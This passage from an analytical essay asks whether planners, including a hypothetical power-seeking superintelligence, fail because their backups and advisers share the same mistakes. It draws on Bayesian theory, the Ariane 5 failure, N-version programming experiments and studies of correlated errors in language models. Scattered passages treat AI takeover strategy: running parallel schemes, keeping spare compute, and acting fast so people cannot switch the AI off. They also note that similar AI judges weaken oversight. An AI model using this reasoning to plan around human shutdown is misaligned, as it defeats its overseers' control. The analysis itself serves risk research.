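If planners go wrong because they leave out hypotheses, they might try to include every one. In the 1960s the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a starting set of probabilities, now called the universal prior, that covers every hypothesis a computer program can express. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe it as the result of running a program made of coin flips on a general-purpose computer. A particular ℓ-bit program has a probability of 2^(−ℓ) of coming up, so simpler hypotheses, which need shorter programs, start with more weight.

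The courier's true rate of 60% would be on this list. If its program were 20 bits longer than the program for 30%, it would start out about a million times less likely than 30%. After about 72 typical trips, the two rates would be equally likely.

The universal prior also has a guarantee that holds even if every hypothesis is false. Define a forecaster's loss on each observation as the logarithm of 1 divided by the probability it gave to what happened, so less expected outcomes add more loss. If a planner averages over hypotheses in the Bayesian way, its total loss never exceeds that of any one hypothesis by more than a fixed amount, which depends only on that hypothesis's starting weight. For a hypothesis written as a 100-bit program, the limit is 100 bits with base-2 logarithms, however long the forecasting goes on.

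Total forecasting loss is a poor guide to whether a plan will work. Suppose an AI puts the chance that people will switch off its computers in the first hour at one in a thousand, and they do. Its forecasting loss is about 10 bits, well within the limit, but its attempt to gain power has failed.

Demski and Garrabrant make a related point about AIXI, an idealised agent designed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter that chooses its actions using this prior. The guarantee for AIXI's forecasts holds whether or not the truth is on its list, but the known proofs that its actions are good assume realizability, meaning that the true environment has a nonzero starting probability. Without realizability, a planner's beliefs may swing back and forth forever, as the courier's did, and its estimates of averages and hidden causes may be badly wrong.

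No computer can run AIXI, and a real planner is also part of the world it is trying to model. An exact model of the world would have to include an exact model of the planner, which would be as big as the planner. People can also respond to the planner's predictions. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone mapping the future route of a road while the builders, who can see the map, deliberately build it elsewhere. People who found out what an AI expected them to do could make its predictions wrong in the same way.

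*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) shows that agents inside the world can, in principle, predict themselves and one another starting from beliefs that include the truth. One of its two constructions relies on a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. The device answers randomly wherever a definite answer would lead to a paradox. Demski and Garrabrant note that models of agents built on such oracles need unlimited processing power. A real planner's processing power is limited, so, as with the Schrödinger equation, it may have the right laws on its list without being able to work out what they imply.

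### Planning for the worst model

A less ambitious option is to look for plans that hold up fairly well across all the beliefs the planner takes seriously. Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989) gave a formal basis for one such rule. The planner keeps a set of probability assignments instead of one, finds each plan's lowest average score under any of them, and picks the plan whose lowest score is highest.

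Suppose the beekeeper consults two advisers. One puts the probability of mites at 90%, pesticide at 5% and hunger at 5%. The other puts mites at 30%, pesticide at 60% and hunger at 10%.

| Pair of remedies | First adviser's probabilities | Second adviser's probabilities | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strips and vapour | 84.6% | 28.2% | 28.2% |
| Strips and moving the hives | 76% | 72% | 72% |

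The rule picks strips and moving the hives. If she instead averaged the two advisers' estimates, trusting the first nine times as much as the second, she would buy strips and vapour, which would score 79% against 75.6% for strips and moving the hives. With that weighting, following the rule lowers her estimated score by about three percentage points but gives her some protection if she has trusted the wrong adviser.

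The rule breaks down if she tries to cover every possibility. Suppose she adds a third set of probabilities in which the cause is certain to be something unknown that none of her remedies can fix. Every pair then has a lowest score of zero, so the rule cannot rank them. To get an answer, she has to limit the probability of the unknown cause, and she sets that limit using the same judgment she was trying to guard against.

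Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have been developing since 2020, applies worst-case planning to hypotheses that describe only part of the world. Suppose the courier's hypothesis is that on any trip, whatever happened before, the chance of finding the bridge raised is between 50% and 75%. This is vague but true. If he plans for the worst rate in that range, he will be prepared for two attempts to fail together up to 56% of the time, well above the real figure of 36%. The hypothesis has to be true for this to work, but it doesn't have to be a complete model of the bridge.

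This relaxes the demand for realizability without removing it, because at least one of the partial hypotheses still has to be true. The courier who considered only 30% and 90% would also have had to consider the range. Very broad hypotheses are more likely to be true, but they provide only weak guarantees. The guarantees also apply mostly to the long run, and they hold only if early mistakes are not fatal.

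### Theories nobody has thought of

The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that scientists have been in the beekeeper's position for most of history. They often support a theory by ruling out its competitors, which works only if the list of candidates is complete. Konstantinou (2022), in *Kyle Stanford, "The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives"*, calls this eliminative inference and recalls the physicist Pierre Duhem's question of whether anyone would dare to claim that no other hypothesis is imaginable.

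In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), Stanford argues that scientists repeatedly failed to think of theories that later scientists took up, even though the evidence available at the time supported those theories about as well as the accepted ones. One of his cases is Charles Darwin, who thought that every part of the body sends tiny particles to the reproductive organs, which pass them on to the young. Stanford thinks Darwin never seriously considered that parents and children might resemble each other because the same inherited material shapes them both. If such failures are common, today's scientists are probably missing alternatives too.

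*What you don't know can't hurt you* (Chakravartty, 2007) defends scientific realism against Stanford's challenge. Scientific realism is roughly the view that our best theories are at least approximately true. Realists often answer arguments from past errors by saying that later theories keep the parts of earlier ones that made them successful. Engineers still use Newton's mechanics to build bridges, although Einstein showed that it is not exactly true.

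The realists' point also applies to planners. The beekeeper can save her colonies without knowing the full biology of mites, as long as she is right about which remedy works. An unconceived alternative hurts a planner only if it changes whether the plans succeed. Many of the alternatives that scientists missed would have made no difference to what anyone did, so we cannot use Stanford's history to estimate how often a planner's shared assumption will be false. His evidence is also about humans, and a superintelligence might think of many possibilities that they would miss.

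### The regress objection

A sceptic might say that none of these remedies solves the underlying problem, because whatever produces the planner's list of alternatives is also part of its world model. If the planner distrusts that source and looks for another, it has to use the same judgment to choose the new one, and so on without end.

Alternatives from one planner don't have to share one error. The beekeeper thought of both the mites and the pesticide, and her remedies for them depend on different beliefs. The sceptic is right that no planner can prove its list complete, but the alternatives can help as long as the planner is able to think of the true explanation.

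Let b be the chance that the truth is something the source could never produce. Suppose that otherwise each new alternative has a 2% chance, independent of the rest, of being the truth. The chance that a list of n alternatives includes the truth is then (1 − b)(1 − 0.98^n). If b is 5%, a list of 100 includes it about 82% of the time, and a list of 1,000 almost 95% of the time. No list can do better than 95%, and the farmer's wells had the same limit, with w in place of b. The regress argument is a good reason to think that b is above zero, but not that it is large.

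The objection also overlooks what planners can learn from the world. The food inspector thought of contaminated strips because her results were so unlikely, and Segrè's measurement forced Los Alamos to abandon the plutonium gun. Other people can also suggest ideas, though this helps less if they share the planner's blind spots. People do get from surprising results to new ideas, but how they do it is still poorly understood, and Wenmackers and Romeijn deliberately leave that step out of their theory. The objection is therefore weaker against a planner that can be surprised and recover than against one that has to think of everything before it acts.

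### What a planner can hedge

A planner can hedge well against alternatives it can name. If the beekeeper suspects the pesticide, she can move the hives, and if she suspects a virus, she can look for a remedy and compare it with the others. She may misjudge how likely each cause is, but she can choose remedies that do reasonably well across a range of probabilities.

She can take only general measures against alternatives she can't name, and the most obvious is to keep something in reserve. Suppose again that she assigns a 20% probability to unknown causes. Buying strips and moving the hives gives her a 57.6% chance of saving her colonies. She could instead buy only the strips, which work 38.4% of the time, and keep the rest of her money. If the strips fail, she can send some dead bees to a laboratory and pay for whatever it recommends. This plan is better if the reserve saves the colonies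 in more than 31% of the cases where the strips fail. She doesn't need to know in advance what the laboratory might find, but the colonies must live long enough for her to act on it.

Reversible steps and small trials also limit the damage from many kinds of mistakes, including ones the beekeeper has never imagined. If moving the hives doesn't help, she can bring them back, and she can try a harsh treatment on two hives before using it on all of them. But if she burns the hives to stop an infection and then learns that the bees were starving, she can't undo it.

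These measures have shared assumptions of their own. A reserve of money is no help if nothing she can buy would work, and a small trial can mislead her if the harm takes a year to appear. An AI making a bid for power could keep spare money and computers, which would help it with many kinds of problems it had not foreseen. Taking small steps and waiting to see what happened would help too, but it would take time and give people longer to notice. Yudkowsky and Soares expect such an AI to prefer fast plans, which would protect it from being stopped halfway but deprive it of some of its best protection against being wrong.

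## Do separate teams, copies and models make separate mistakes?

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5, a new European rocket, swung off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its flight. It carried two identical computers that tracked its position and speed, so one could take over if the other failed. Both ran software from an older rocket, Ariane 4. The software converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a format that could not hold anything above 32,767. On Ariane 4 the number never got that large, but Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed faster. When the number exceeded the limit, the backup computer shut down, and the main computer did the same less than a tenth of a second later. The steering system then read the main computer's error report as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

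The engineers had considered this kind of error. They protected four of seven risky conversions and left the other three unprotected to save computing time, because they believed those values would stay within limits, as they did on Ariane 4. The official inquiry, led by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions, found that the designers had thought mainly about random hardware faults, which a second computer guards against well. But the second computer relied on the same assumption about horizontal speed as the first.

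If another team had written the backup's software, it might have protected the conversion. But the requirements for these computers left out Ariane 5's flight path, so both teams would have lacked the information they needed.

A planner that doubts its own judgment can ask a copy of itself, a separate team or a different kind of AI to check the plan. The check helps less if the checker tends to make the same mistakes as the planner. Researchers have measured this overlap in software since the 1980s and more recently in language models.

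### Twenty-seven programs for one job

In N-version programming, which Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed in the 1970s, several teams write the same program without consulting one another. The computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. If each of three versions fails once in a thousand runs, and the failures are independent, two or more will fail on the same run about three times in a million.

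*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that reads simulated radar signals and decides whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. They could use textbooks but not discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran it on a million more and compared its results with those of a program they trusted.

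Six of the programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of those. Independent failures would have produced about 127 tests with multiple failures, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?*, a 2026 blog post. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently at the 99% confidence level.

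The shared faults involved programs from both universities, so a common teacher does not explain them. One part of the task was to tell whether three points lie on a straight line, which a programmer can check by measuring the angle at one of them. The angle is zero if the other two points lie in the same direction and 180 degrees if they lie on opposite sides. More than one student forgot the second case. The student with the most experience of this kind of work made several mistakes that others also made.

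Similar faults did not always cause shared failures. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but does on a computer that rounds its numbers. This fault made each of the four programs fail at least 71 times, but it made more than one of them fail on the same test only eight times.

Voting still helped. A single program failed about 7 times in 10,000 tests, while a group of three failed about 4 times in 100,000, or roughly 17 times less often. If the failures had been independent, groups of three would have failed only about once in a million tests.

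### The dispute over the experiment

Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, criticised the study. They argued that the study's student programmers had worked casually, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that stricter methods would have removed most of the faults. They also said their own experiments had produced different results. In one, six teams writing flight-control software removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

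Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that the critics had counted the wrong thing. Two programs can contain different faults and still fail on the same input, and voting fails when the outputs are wrong together, whatever the cause. They found no sign that the flight-control team had tested for independence. They also pointed out that their students' programs had failed less often than those in the critics' earlier experiments, where figures were available. The team on a later NASA project, which included Kelly, also rejected independence, using 20 programs from four universities.

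That reply settles the narrow question of independence, at least for those programs, but the critics were right that working methods matter. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) reports that later experiments with stricter procedures and more testing found fewer similar faults. In one of them, 11 of 12 programs had no known faults after the second round of acceptance tests. When most versions are right, a majority vote usually gives the right answer, even if the few remaining faults overlap.

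Bishop also suggests that the missile task exaggerated the problem. Much of its logic combines conditions with "or", as in "launch if A or B or C holds". If A is true, the result is correct even when a program gets B wrong, so the mistake shows only when all the other conditions are false. Two unrelated mistakes can therefore show up on the same inputs. Bishop estimates that this effect could make shared failures ten or a hundred times as common as independence predicts, and suggests that the missile task may be close to a worst case. But the NASA programs had little logic of this kind, and using a typical group of three instead of a single program still reduced the failure rate only about fourfold.

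### Why people who never meet fail together

Eckhardt and Lee's 1985 model explains how programmers who have no contact can still write programs that fail together. Some inputs are harder than others, just as some environments are harder on hardware in Littlewood's theory. Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen programmer's program fails on input x. Two programs written separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)², so their failures are independent on any one input. Over all inputs, however, they fail together more often than independence predicts, as the farmer's wells did, unless every input is equally hard.

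Suppose 90% of inputs have a failure chance of 0.001 and the other 10% have a failure chance of 0.1.

1. One program fails with probability 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0109.
2. If two programs failed independently, both would fail with probability 0.0109², or about 0.00012.
3. In fact both fail with probability 0.9 × 0.001² + 0.1 × 0.1², or about 0.001.

The two programs fail together about 8.4 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. About 92% of each program's failures happen on hard inputs. So when one program fails, the input is probably hard, and the chance that the other also fails rises from 1.1% to 9.2%.

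A vote among three such programs fails 0.28% of the time, about four times less often than one program alone. If the programs failed independently, the vote would fail 31 times less often than one program. For a planner, the equivalent of a hard input is a situation that misleads most people who think about it, and hiring more teams does not make that situation easier.

In 1989 Littlewood and Miller extended the model to programs written by different methods. If the two methods find different inputs hard, their programs can fail together less often than independence predicts. Suppose a second method also struggles with 10% of inputs, but a different 10%. Each program alone still fails with probability 0.0109, but the chance that both fail is now:

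0.8 × 0.001 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0000208

That is almost six times lower than independence predicts, and 48 times lower than for two programs written by the same method. The covariance is negative, as in the example of the farmer's well under the neighbour's field.

Bishop describes nuclear reactor protection software written by teams in England, Norway and Finland. Researchers later switched the programs' faults back on, one pair at a time. In some pairs, one program's fault could only produce a wrong "1" and the other's only a wrong "0", so the two were never wrong together. Other pairs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

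But many changes that look like different methods leave the same inputs hard to handle. In the experiments Bishop reviews, programming language had little to do with how many faults the versions shared. Varying the language mostly adds tactical diversity. Bishop also warns that every version can correctly implement the wrong requirement, as might have happened on Ariane 5. Bishop suggests using protective systems that work in different ways instead of several programs that do the same job.

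Testing can't easily show that two versions are independent enough for very dangerous work. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) considers three programs that each run once a second and fail once in a million runs. If the failures are independent, the probability that a majority vote goes wrong in an hour is about one in 90 million. If they may not be, it could be anything from zero to about 1%. To find out by testing, engineers would have to wait for extremely rare events. For a system meant to fail once in a billion ten-hour flights, even 10,000 copies running at once would take more than a century, on average, to produce one failure. A planner that has never seen its backups fail together therefore has much less evidence that they are independent than it might think.

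### Forty-eight programs by AI

AI coding agents, which are language models with tools for writing, running and correcting code, have made it cheap to write many versions of a program. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with these agents, using the original specification. The study had 23 models, spread across five agent systems, each attempt the program in three programming languages, which gave 69 attempts. Of these, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and went on to a million more.

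Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed. But on 429 tests, at least two programs failed together, compared with about 115 tests expected if failures were independent. Programs written by different companies' agents in different languages often failed on exactly the same tests.

One mistake in geometry caused most of the overlap. The task is to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many of the programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but the smallest circle that contains them can be much smaller. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) lie almost in a line. They fit inside a circle of radius 5, but the circle that passes through all three has a radius of 13. A program with this fault would incorrectly output that they don't fit in a circle of radius 6.

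Ron and colleagues then tried every possible group of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68% of the groups never failed. The researchers take this as strong evidence that the method is useful despite the shared faults.

The average makes voting look better than it was for most programs. One very bad program failed 10,469 times, more than half of the total, and any two good programs could outvote it. The other 47 averaged about 173 failures each, so a group average of 131 is a modest improvement for them. The groups that failed at least once averaged about 416 failures, close to the 419 tests on which at least two programs in each language failed. Voting usually eliminated all the failures unique to one program but almost none of those caused by the shared mistake.

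The experiment covers a single task, and the models may have learned from much of the same text. Even so, the programs by OpenAI's Codex that passed the acceptance tests did not share the geometry mistake, and they all passed the million tests without a failure. Anyone who knew this in advance would have done better to use one of them than to hold a vote.

### Choosing the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and four options per question, pairs that were both wrong chose the same answer 60% of the time. Random choices among the three wrong options would agree 33% of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices among the wrong options.

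Some of this agreement comes from the test rather than the models, because a good test includes tempting wrong options. People who fall for them also agree with one another. But the study found more agreement between models from the same company or with the same basic design. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after the researchers controlled for company and design.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. The correction matters because two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right, or both be wrong, on 82% of questions even if they have nothing to do with each other. The basic formula is:

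similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A score of 0 means the models agree no more than unrelated models of the same accuracy would, and a score of 1 means they always agree. The score counts different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those in its band from other developers. The more accurate models were more alike, and harder questions explained little of the trend.

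This means that shared mistakes make up a larger part of the mistakes better models still make, but it doesn't mean that better models make more shared mistakes in total. Two models that are each wrong on 5% of questions can share a wrong answer on at most 5% of questions, however alike they are. Littlewood raised the possibility that β, the share of machine failures with a common cause, could also rise as the parts improve.

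Not every comparison shows the trend. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the two best performers on 62 tasks, Claude and Gemini, made almost unrelated errors (a correlation of 0.12). The weaker models' errors had an average correlation of 0.90.

Shared mistakes also weaken checking. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge, without an answer key, whether other models' written answers were correct. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers accounted for how accurate the judged models were. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1's. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model got 41% right and Llama 3.1 got 51%. If a planner asks a similar planner to check its plan, the checker may approve a mistake they share. Developers who use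 one AI to supervise another run the same risk.

### How many opinions is a panel worth?

A simple formula converts a panel of similar voters into an equivalent number of independent ones. Let n be the number of voters and r the correlation between the errors of any two of them. If r is 0, the errors are unrelated, and if r is 1, the voters are always wrong together. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) gives the effective number of voters as:

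n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) derives it from the variance of the vote. The steps below assume that each voter is right with probability p.

1. With m independent voters, the share of correct votes has a variance of p(1 − p)/m.
2. With n voters whose correlation is r, the variance is p(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)r)/n.
3. The two are equal when m is n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

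As the panel grows, the effective number of independent voters rises towards 1/r but never exceeds it. Suppose 100 voters are each right 60% of the time. If they are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If r is 0.4, they are equivalent to about two and a half independent voters, and by the same approximation the majority is right only about 63% of the time.

Measurements of language models give low numbers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* covers AI judges, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a panel of nine. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compared repeated answers from one model with answers from different models, on questions asking for a rough numerical estimate. The table applies the formula to the correlations from these papers.

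| Panel | Size | Average correlation | Effective number | Limit for a panel of any size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated answers from one small model | 30 | 0.906 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Answers from different small models | 30 | 0.591 | 1.65 | 1.69 |
| AI judges | 9 | 0.391 | 2.18 | 2.56 |

Asking one model 30 times was hardly better than asking it once. Asking different models was better, but 30 of their answers were still worth fewer than two independent ones. Errors in the answer key can make models appear to share mistakes, but removing the doubtful questions changed the shared error by only about 5%.

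The effective number describes how much an average improves, so it can mislead someone who is counting on backups. The farmer's wells each fail 60% of the time, and two of them fail together 40% of the time, which gives a correlation of one in six. By the formula, any number of her wells is equivalent to at most six independent ones. Six independent wells would all fail less than 5% of the time, but hers will all fail at least 20% of the time, however many she digs, because that is the chance that the map is wrong.

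*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found a similar gap in real models. All 15 models in one group were wrong on 16 of 480 questions, or about 3%. A standard statistical model based on the average correlation between pairs, 0.46, predicted far fewer. Matching the real figure would have required a correlation of 0.88. The gap remained with only one model from each company. Sixteen questions are too few to measure the gap precisely, but *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* reports the same pattern. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independence predicted fewer than one.

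### Having the right answer and not choosing it

A majority vote can be wrong even when some members of the group are right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 four-option multiple-choice questions about Colombian law. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5% correctly. A majority vote of all 15 was correct on 84.3%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

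The vote got about 257 questions right, the best model got about 276, and at least one model was right on about 300. Of the roughly 48 questions the vote missed, at least one model had chosen the right answer on 43, and all 15 models missed the other five.

A more varied group is more likely to include the right answer, but somebody still has to pick it out. A majority vote works badly when a wrong answer is popular. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option. The vote also counted all 15 models equally, although six scored below 0.71. Following the best model would have worked better, but the researchers knew which one was best only because they had the correct answers.

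Manrique and colleagues write that the group "knows" the answer, which I think claims too much. If fifteen people guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time. Individually, the models did far better than chance, but the group's 98.4% does not show that at least one model had good reasons for its choice on nearly every question. Some of the hardest questions were also unfair because they depended on a document the models had not received.

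Voting helped more in the programming experiment because most of the programs were right about everything, whereas most models were often wrong on hard questions about Colombian law. Manrique and colleagues conclude that greater reliability must come from better models or access to legal sources, not from combining opinions. Their result does not rule out a more sophisticated way of combining answers, such as giving more weight to models that have done well before.

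A planner that can try several answers has less need to select the right one in advance. The farmer can drill all five wells and see which one fills with water. An AI that ran several schemes at once could do the same, as long as one failure did not spoil the others. For such a planner, a group that contains the right answer 98.4% of the time might be enough. But some decisions, such as whether and when to begin, allow only one choice, so the planner has to select an answer before it knows which is right.

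### From test questions to plans

Forecasting is closer to planning than multiple-choice tests are. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, so the three together were worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. The paper cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, so a large crowd of people could be worth between three and ten independent forecasters.

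Some of the models' shared mistakes may come from sound reasoning. If an unlikely event happens, everyone who sensibly thought it unlikely is wrong in the same direction. The comparison with humans is rough because the human figures come from other studies, and much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4o.

Strategic mistakes differ from the errors in all these studies. A legal question has the same correct answer whoever answers it, but the success of a plan to gain power depends on how people react to it. A planner might also leave the right answer off its list of options, and then, as with misspecification, every adviser it consults is choosing among false answers. Models might share such mistakes more often than they share test errors, because they learned about people from similar books and websites, or they might share them less often, and a test with an answer key can't settle which.

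Evidence from today's models also may not apply to a superintelligence. The trend towards more similar errors comes from models that companies trained in similar ways on similar data, and it may not continue in a system built differently. A superintelligence might make so few mistakes that it would hardly matter how many its copies shared.

If a superintelligence did rely on copies of itself, the closest evidence here is the small model whose 30 answers were worth 1.1 independent ones. But nobody had asked that model to disagree with itself. A superintelligence could give its copies different information or have them start from opposite assumptions, an approach that Littlewood and Miller's result supports. To choose those assumptions well, it would need some idea of where its own thinking was likely to be wrong. The Ariane engineers, for example, could have given one computer different software,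 but they had no reason to choose a version designed for a faster rocket.

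## Can a planner discover the shared mistake before its backups run out?

The two computers on Ariane 5 failed less than a tenth of a second apart, so nobody could learn from the first failure in time to prevent the second. Many planners have more time. The farmer who hired five crews for the same day could instead drill her wells one at a time, and each dry well would be evidence that her map is wrong.

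### Learning from a dry well

Before she drills, the farmer thinks there is a 20% chance that the map is wrong. If it is right, half of all wells are dry, and if it is wrong, all of them are. Suppose the first well is dry:

1. The chance that the map is wrong and the well is dry is 0.2 × 1, or 0.2.
2. The chance that the map is right and the well is dry is 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4.
3. Given a dry well, the chance that the map is wrong is therefore 0.2 / 0.6, or 33%.

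Each further dry well doubles the odds that the map is wrong. The last column of the table is for a second farmer, who has the same land but starts out thinking her map has only a one in a thousand chance of being wrong.

| Dry wells so far | Chance that the map is wrong | Chance that the next well works | Second farmer's chance that the map is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 40% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 0.2% |
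| 2 | 50% | 25% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 67% | 17% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 80% | 10% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 89% | 6% | 3.1% |

If the wells failed independently, the next one would have a 40% chance of striking water no matter how many had been dry. The chance falls only because the wells depend on the same assumption. The second farmer runs out of wells while she still thinks the map is almost certainly right. She would need ten dry wells before she thought it was as likely to be wrong as right.

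A failure multiplies the odds that the assumption is false by g/f, where g and f are the chances that a plan fails when the assumption is false and when it is true. Plans that rarely fail when the assumption is true therefore expose a false one quickly. If a well on the right land failed only one time in ten, a single dry well would raise the farmer's doubt from 20% to 71%. If g were 0.7 and f were 0.5, each failure would multiply the odds by only 1.4, so this milder error would take longer to find, though it would do less harm in the meantime.

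All of this assumes the farmer has no other explanation for the dry well. If the drill broke halfway down, the failure is not evidence against the map. But a planner that looks for a local cause can nearly always find one, and if it accepts every such explanation, it will never doubt the assumptions its plans share.

### All at once or one at a time

If the farmer drills one well at a time and stops when she finds water, she drills 2.55 wells on average instead of five. Her chance of finding water is still 77.5%, because she is relying on the same five wells.

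A planner who drills wells one at a time can't improve her chances of success by reacting to each failure if all she learns is that the well was dry. She drills again only after a failure, so she could have decided in advance where to drill after each one, and then drilled all those wells on the first day. Drilling them in turn only saves money, unless she thinks of something new along the way or learns more from a failure than the fact that it happened.

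Suppose she can also drill in her neighbour's field, where each well has a 20% chance of working if the map is right and a 70% chance if it is wrong. Suppose too that she can tell from the rock in her first hole whether the aquifer is there.

| How she uses five attempts | Chance of water |
|---|---|
| Five wells on her own land | 77.5% |
| Three on her own land and two next door, the best fixed mix | 91.8% |
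| One well on her own land, then up to four wherever the rock suggests | 97.3% |

The last plan needs only two rounds of drilling, because she can drill the final four wells on the same day. A planner can therefore get most of the benefit of learning by making one informative attempt and then several at once.

Starting everything together is better when time is short. If summer were so close that she could drill only two wells in turn, her chance of water would be 60%. It is also better when one failure endangers the remaining plans. Suppose an AI had five schemes with the same odds as the wells, and each failure brought a 30% chance that people would stop all the rest. Trying them in turn would succeed about 61% of the time, against 77.5% for trying them together. But an AI that started all five together would be relying on its first picture of the world for every one of them.

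### What makes a test useful

A planner can test an assumption without risking a whole plan. The traveller could have checked her departure time by rereading her booking, and the farmer could pay a surveyor to look for the aquifer. Even an expensive test is useful only if the likelihood of its result depends on whether the assumption is true.

Suppose the surveyor's instruments indicate water 90% of the time when there is an aquifer and 10% of the time when there isn't. If he reports water, the chance that the map is wrong falls from 20% to 2.7%.

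Now suppose his readings are patchy and he fills the gaps from the map. He then reports water 95% of the time when there is an aquifer, but also 80% of the time when there isn't. The same report now lowers the chance of a wrong map only to 17%. If the farmer doesn't know he does this, she will think she has nearly settled the question. She would have done better with no survey, because she might then have kept some money for the tank. Israel's analysts had the same trouble in 1973, when they relied on a theory about Egypt to interpret the evidence they should have used to test it.

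The courier could have learned from trips he was already making that both his bridge schedules were false. To find a mistake sooner, a planner has to know which beliefs to test, and the most dangerous ones may be those it has never put into words.

### A routine for finding assumptions

In the late 1980s and early 1990s, researchers at RAND, an American research institute, developed a method for this while helping the US Army plan up to thirty years ahead. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, set out five steps:

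1. The planners list the important assumptions behind an existing plan. An assumption is important if the plan would have to change significantly were it false.
2. They decide how far ahead to look and ask which of these assumptions some plausible event could overturn within that time.
3. For each vulnerable assumption, they choose signposts, which are events or thresholds that clearly show it becoming more or less secure.
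4. They choose shaping actions, which are meant to keep the assumption true or, if its failure would be welcome, to bring that about.
5. They choose hedging actions, which prepare the organisation for the assumption failing anyway.

Dewar's later book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, illustrates the steps with a dinner for two on a restaurant's patio. The plan assumes fine weather. A forecast of rain that morning is a signpost, and a diner who sees it can postpone the dinner or move it indoors. The plan also assumes that an unreliable car will make the trip. Repairing the car is a shaping action because it makes the assumption more likely to hold. Asking a neighbour in advance to lend a car is a hedging action because it helps only if the assumption fails.

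The first step, identifying a plan's assumptions, is the hardest because organisations rarely write them down. Dewar and his colleagues suggest looking for places where a plan makes a real choice and asking what the world would have to be like for that choice to be right. An army that decides to stress attack over defence, for example, must believe something about its enemies or its weapons. When the researchers applied the method to a draft of the Army's future doctrine, they and the doctrine's developers agreed on 23 assumptions, eight of which the documents did not state. The researchers published a sample of the list, in which they considered only the unstated assumptions arguably important. One was that the Army's long-range weapons would work well enough to matter in battle.

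Planners can also recognise a change and wrongly decide it won't affect them. Dewar and colleagues describe Swiss watchmakers who produced the first digital watch, dismissed it as a curiosity and then lost much of the market to Japanese firms. A plan can itself introduce new assumptions. Dewar imagines a company that answers a competitor by rebuilding its factories in an unusual way. The company now depends on the new equipment arriving on time and on interest rates staying steady, neither of which its original market study covered.

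For hedging actions, the researchers recommend describing a fictional world in which the assumption has already failed, then planning for that world. Treating a possible failure as certain for a while is meant to make people take it seriously enough to plan for it. Signposts, like the surveyor's report, must be unambiguous and must not result from someone's attempt to mislead.

It is hard to say how well the method works. Dewar and colleagues admit that planners cannot know when they have found every assumption, although repeated rounds should find more. They also say nothing done in the short term can prove a planning method's worth. The evidence in Dewar's later book is mostly anecdotal. In late 2000 his team told a manufacturer's head of planning that the company's plans seemed to assume the economic boom would continue. The head of planning was surprised and agreed to think about a downturn,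 but the market fell before the company had fully done so.

A computer can do part of the search. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert, 2019) describes a method that combines assumption-based planning with simulations that test a strategy against a very large number of possible futures. According to RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, analysts then look for what distinguishes the futures in which the plan fails from those in which it succeeds. If it fails in nearly every future where a particular belief is false, that belief is an assumption worth watching. The simulations can vary only what someone thought to include, so the method works better for assumptions that planners have neglected than for ones they have never imagined.

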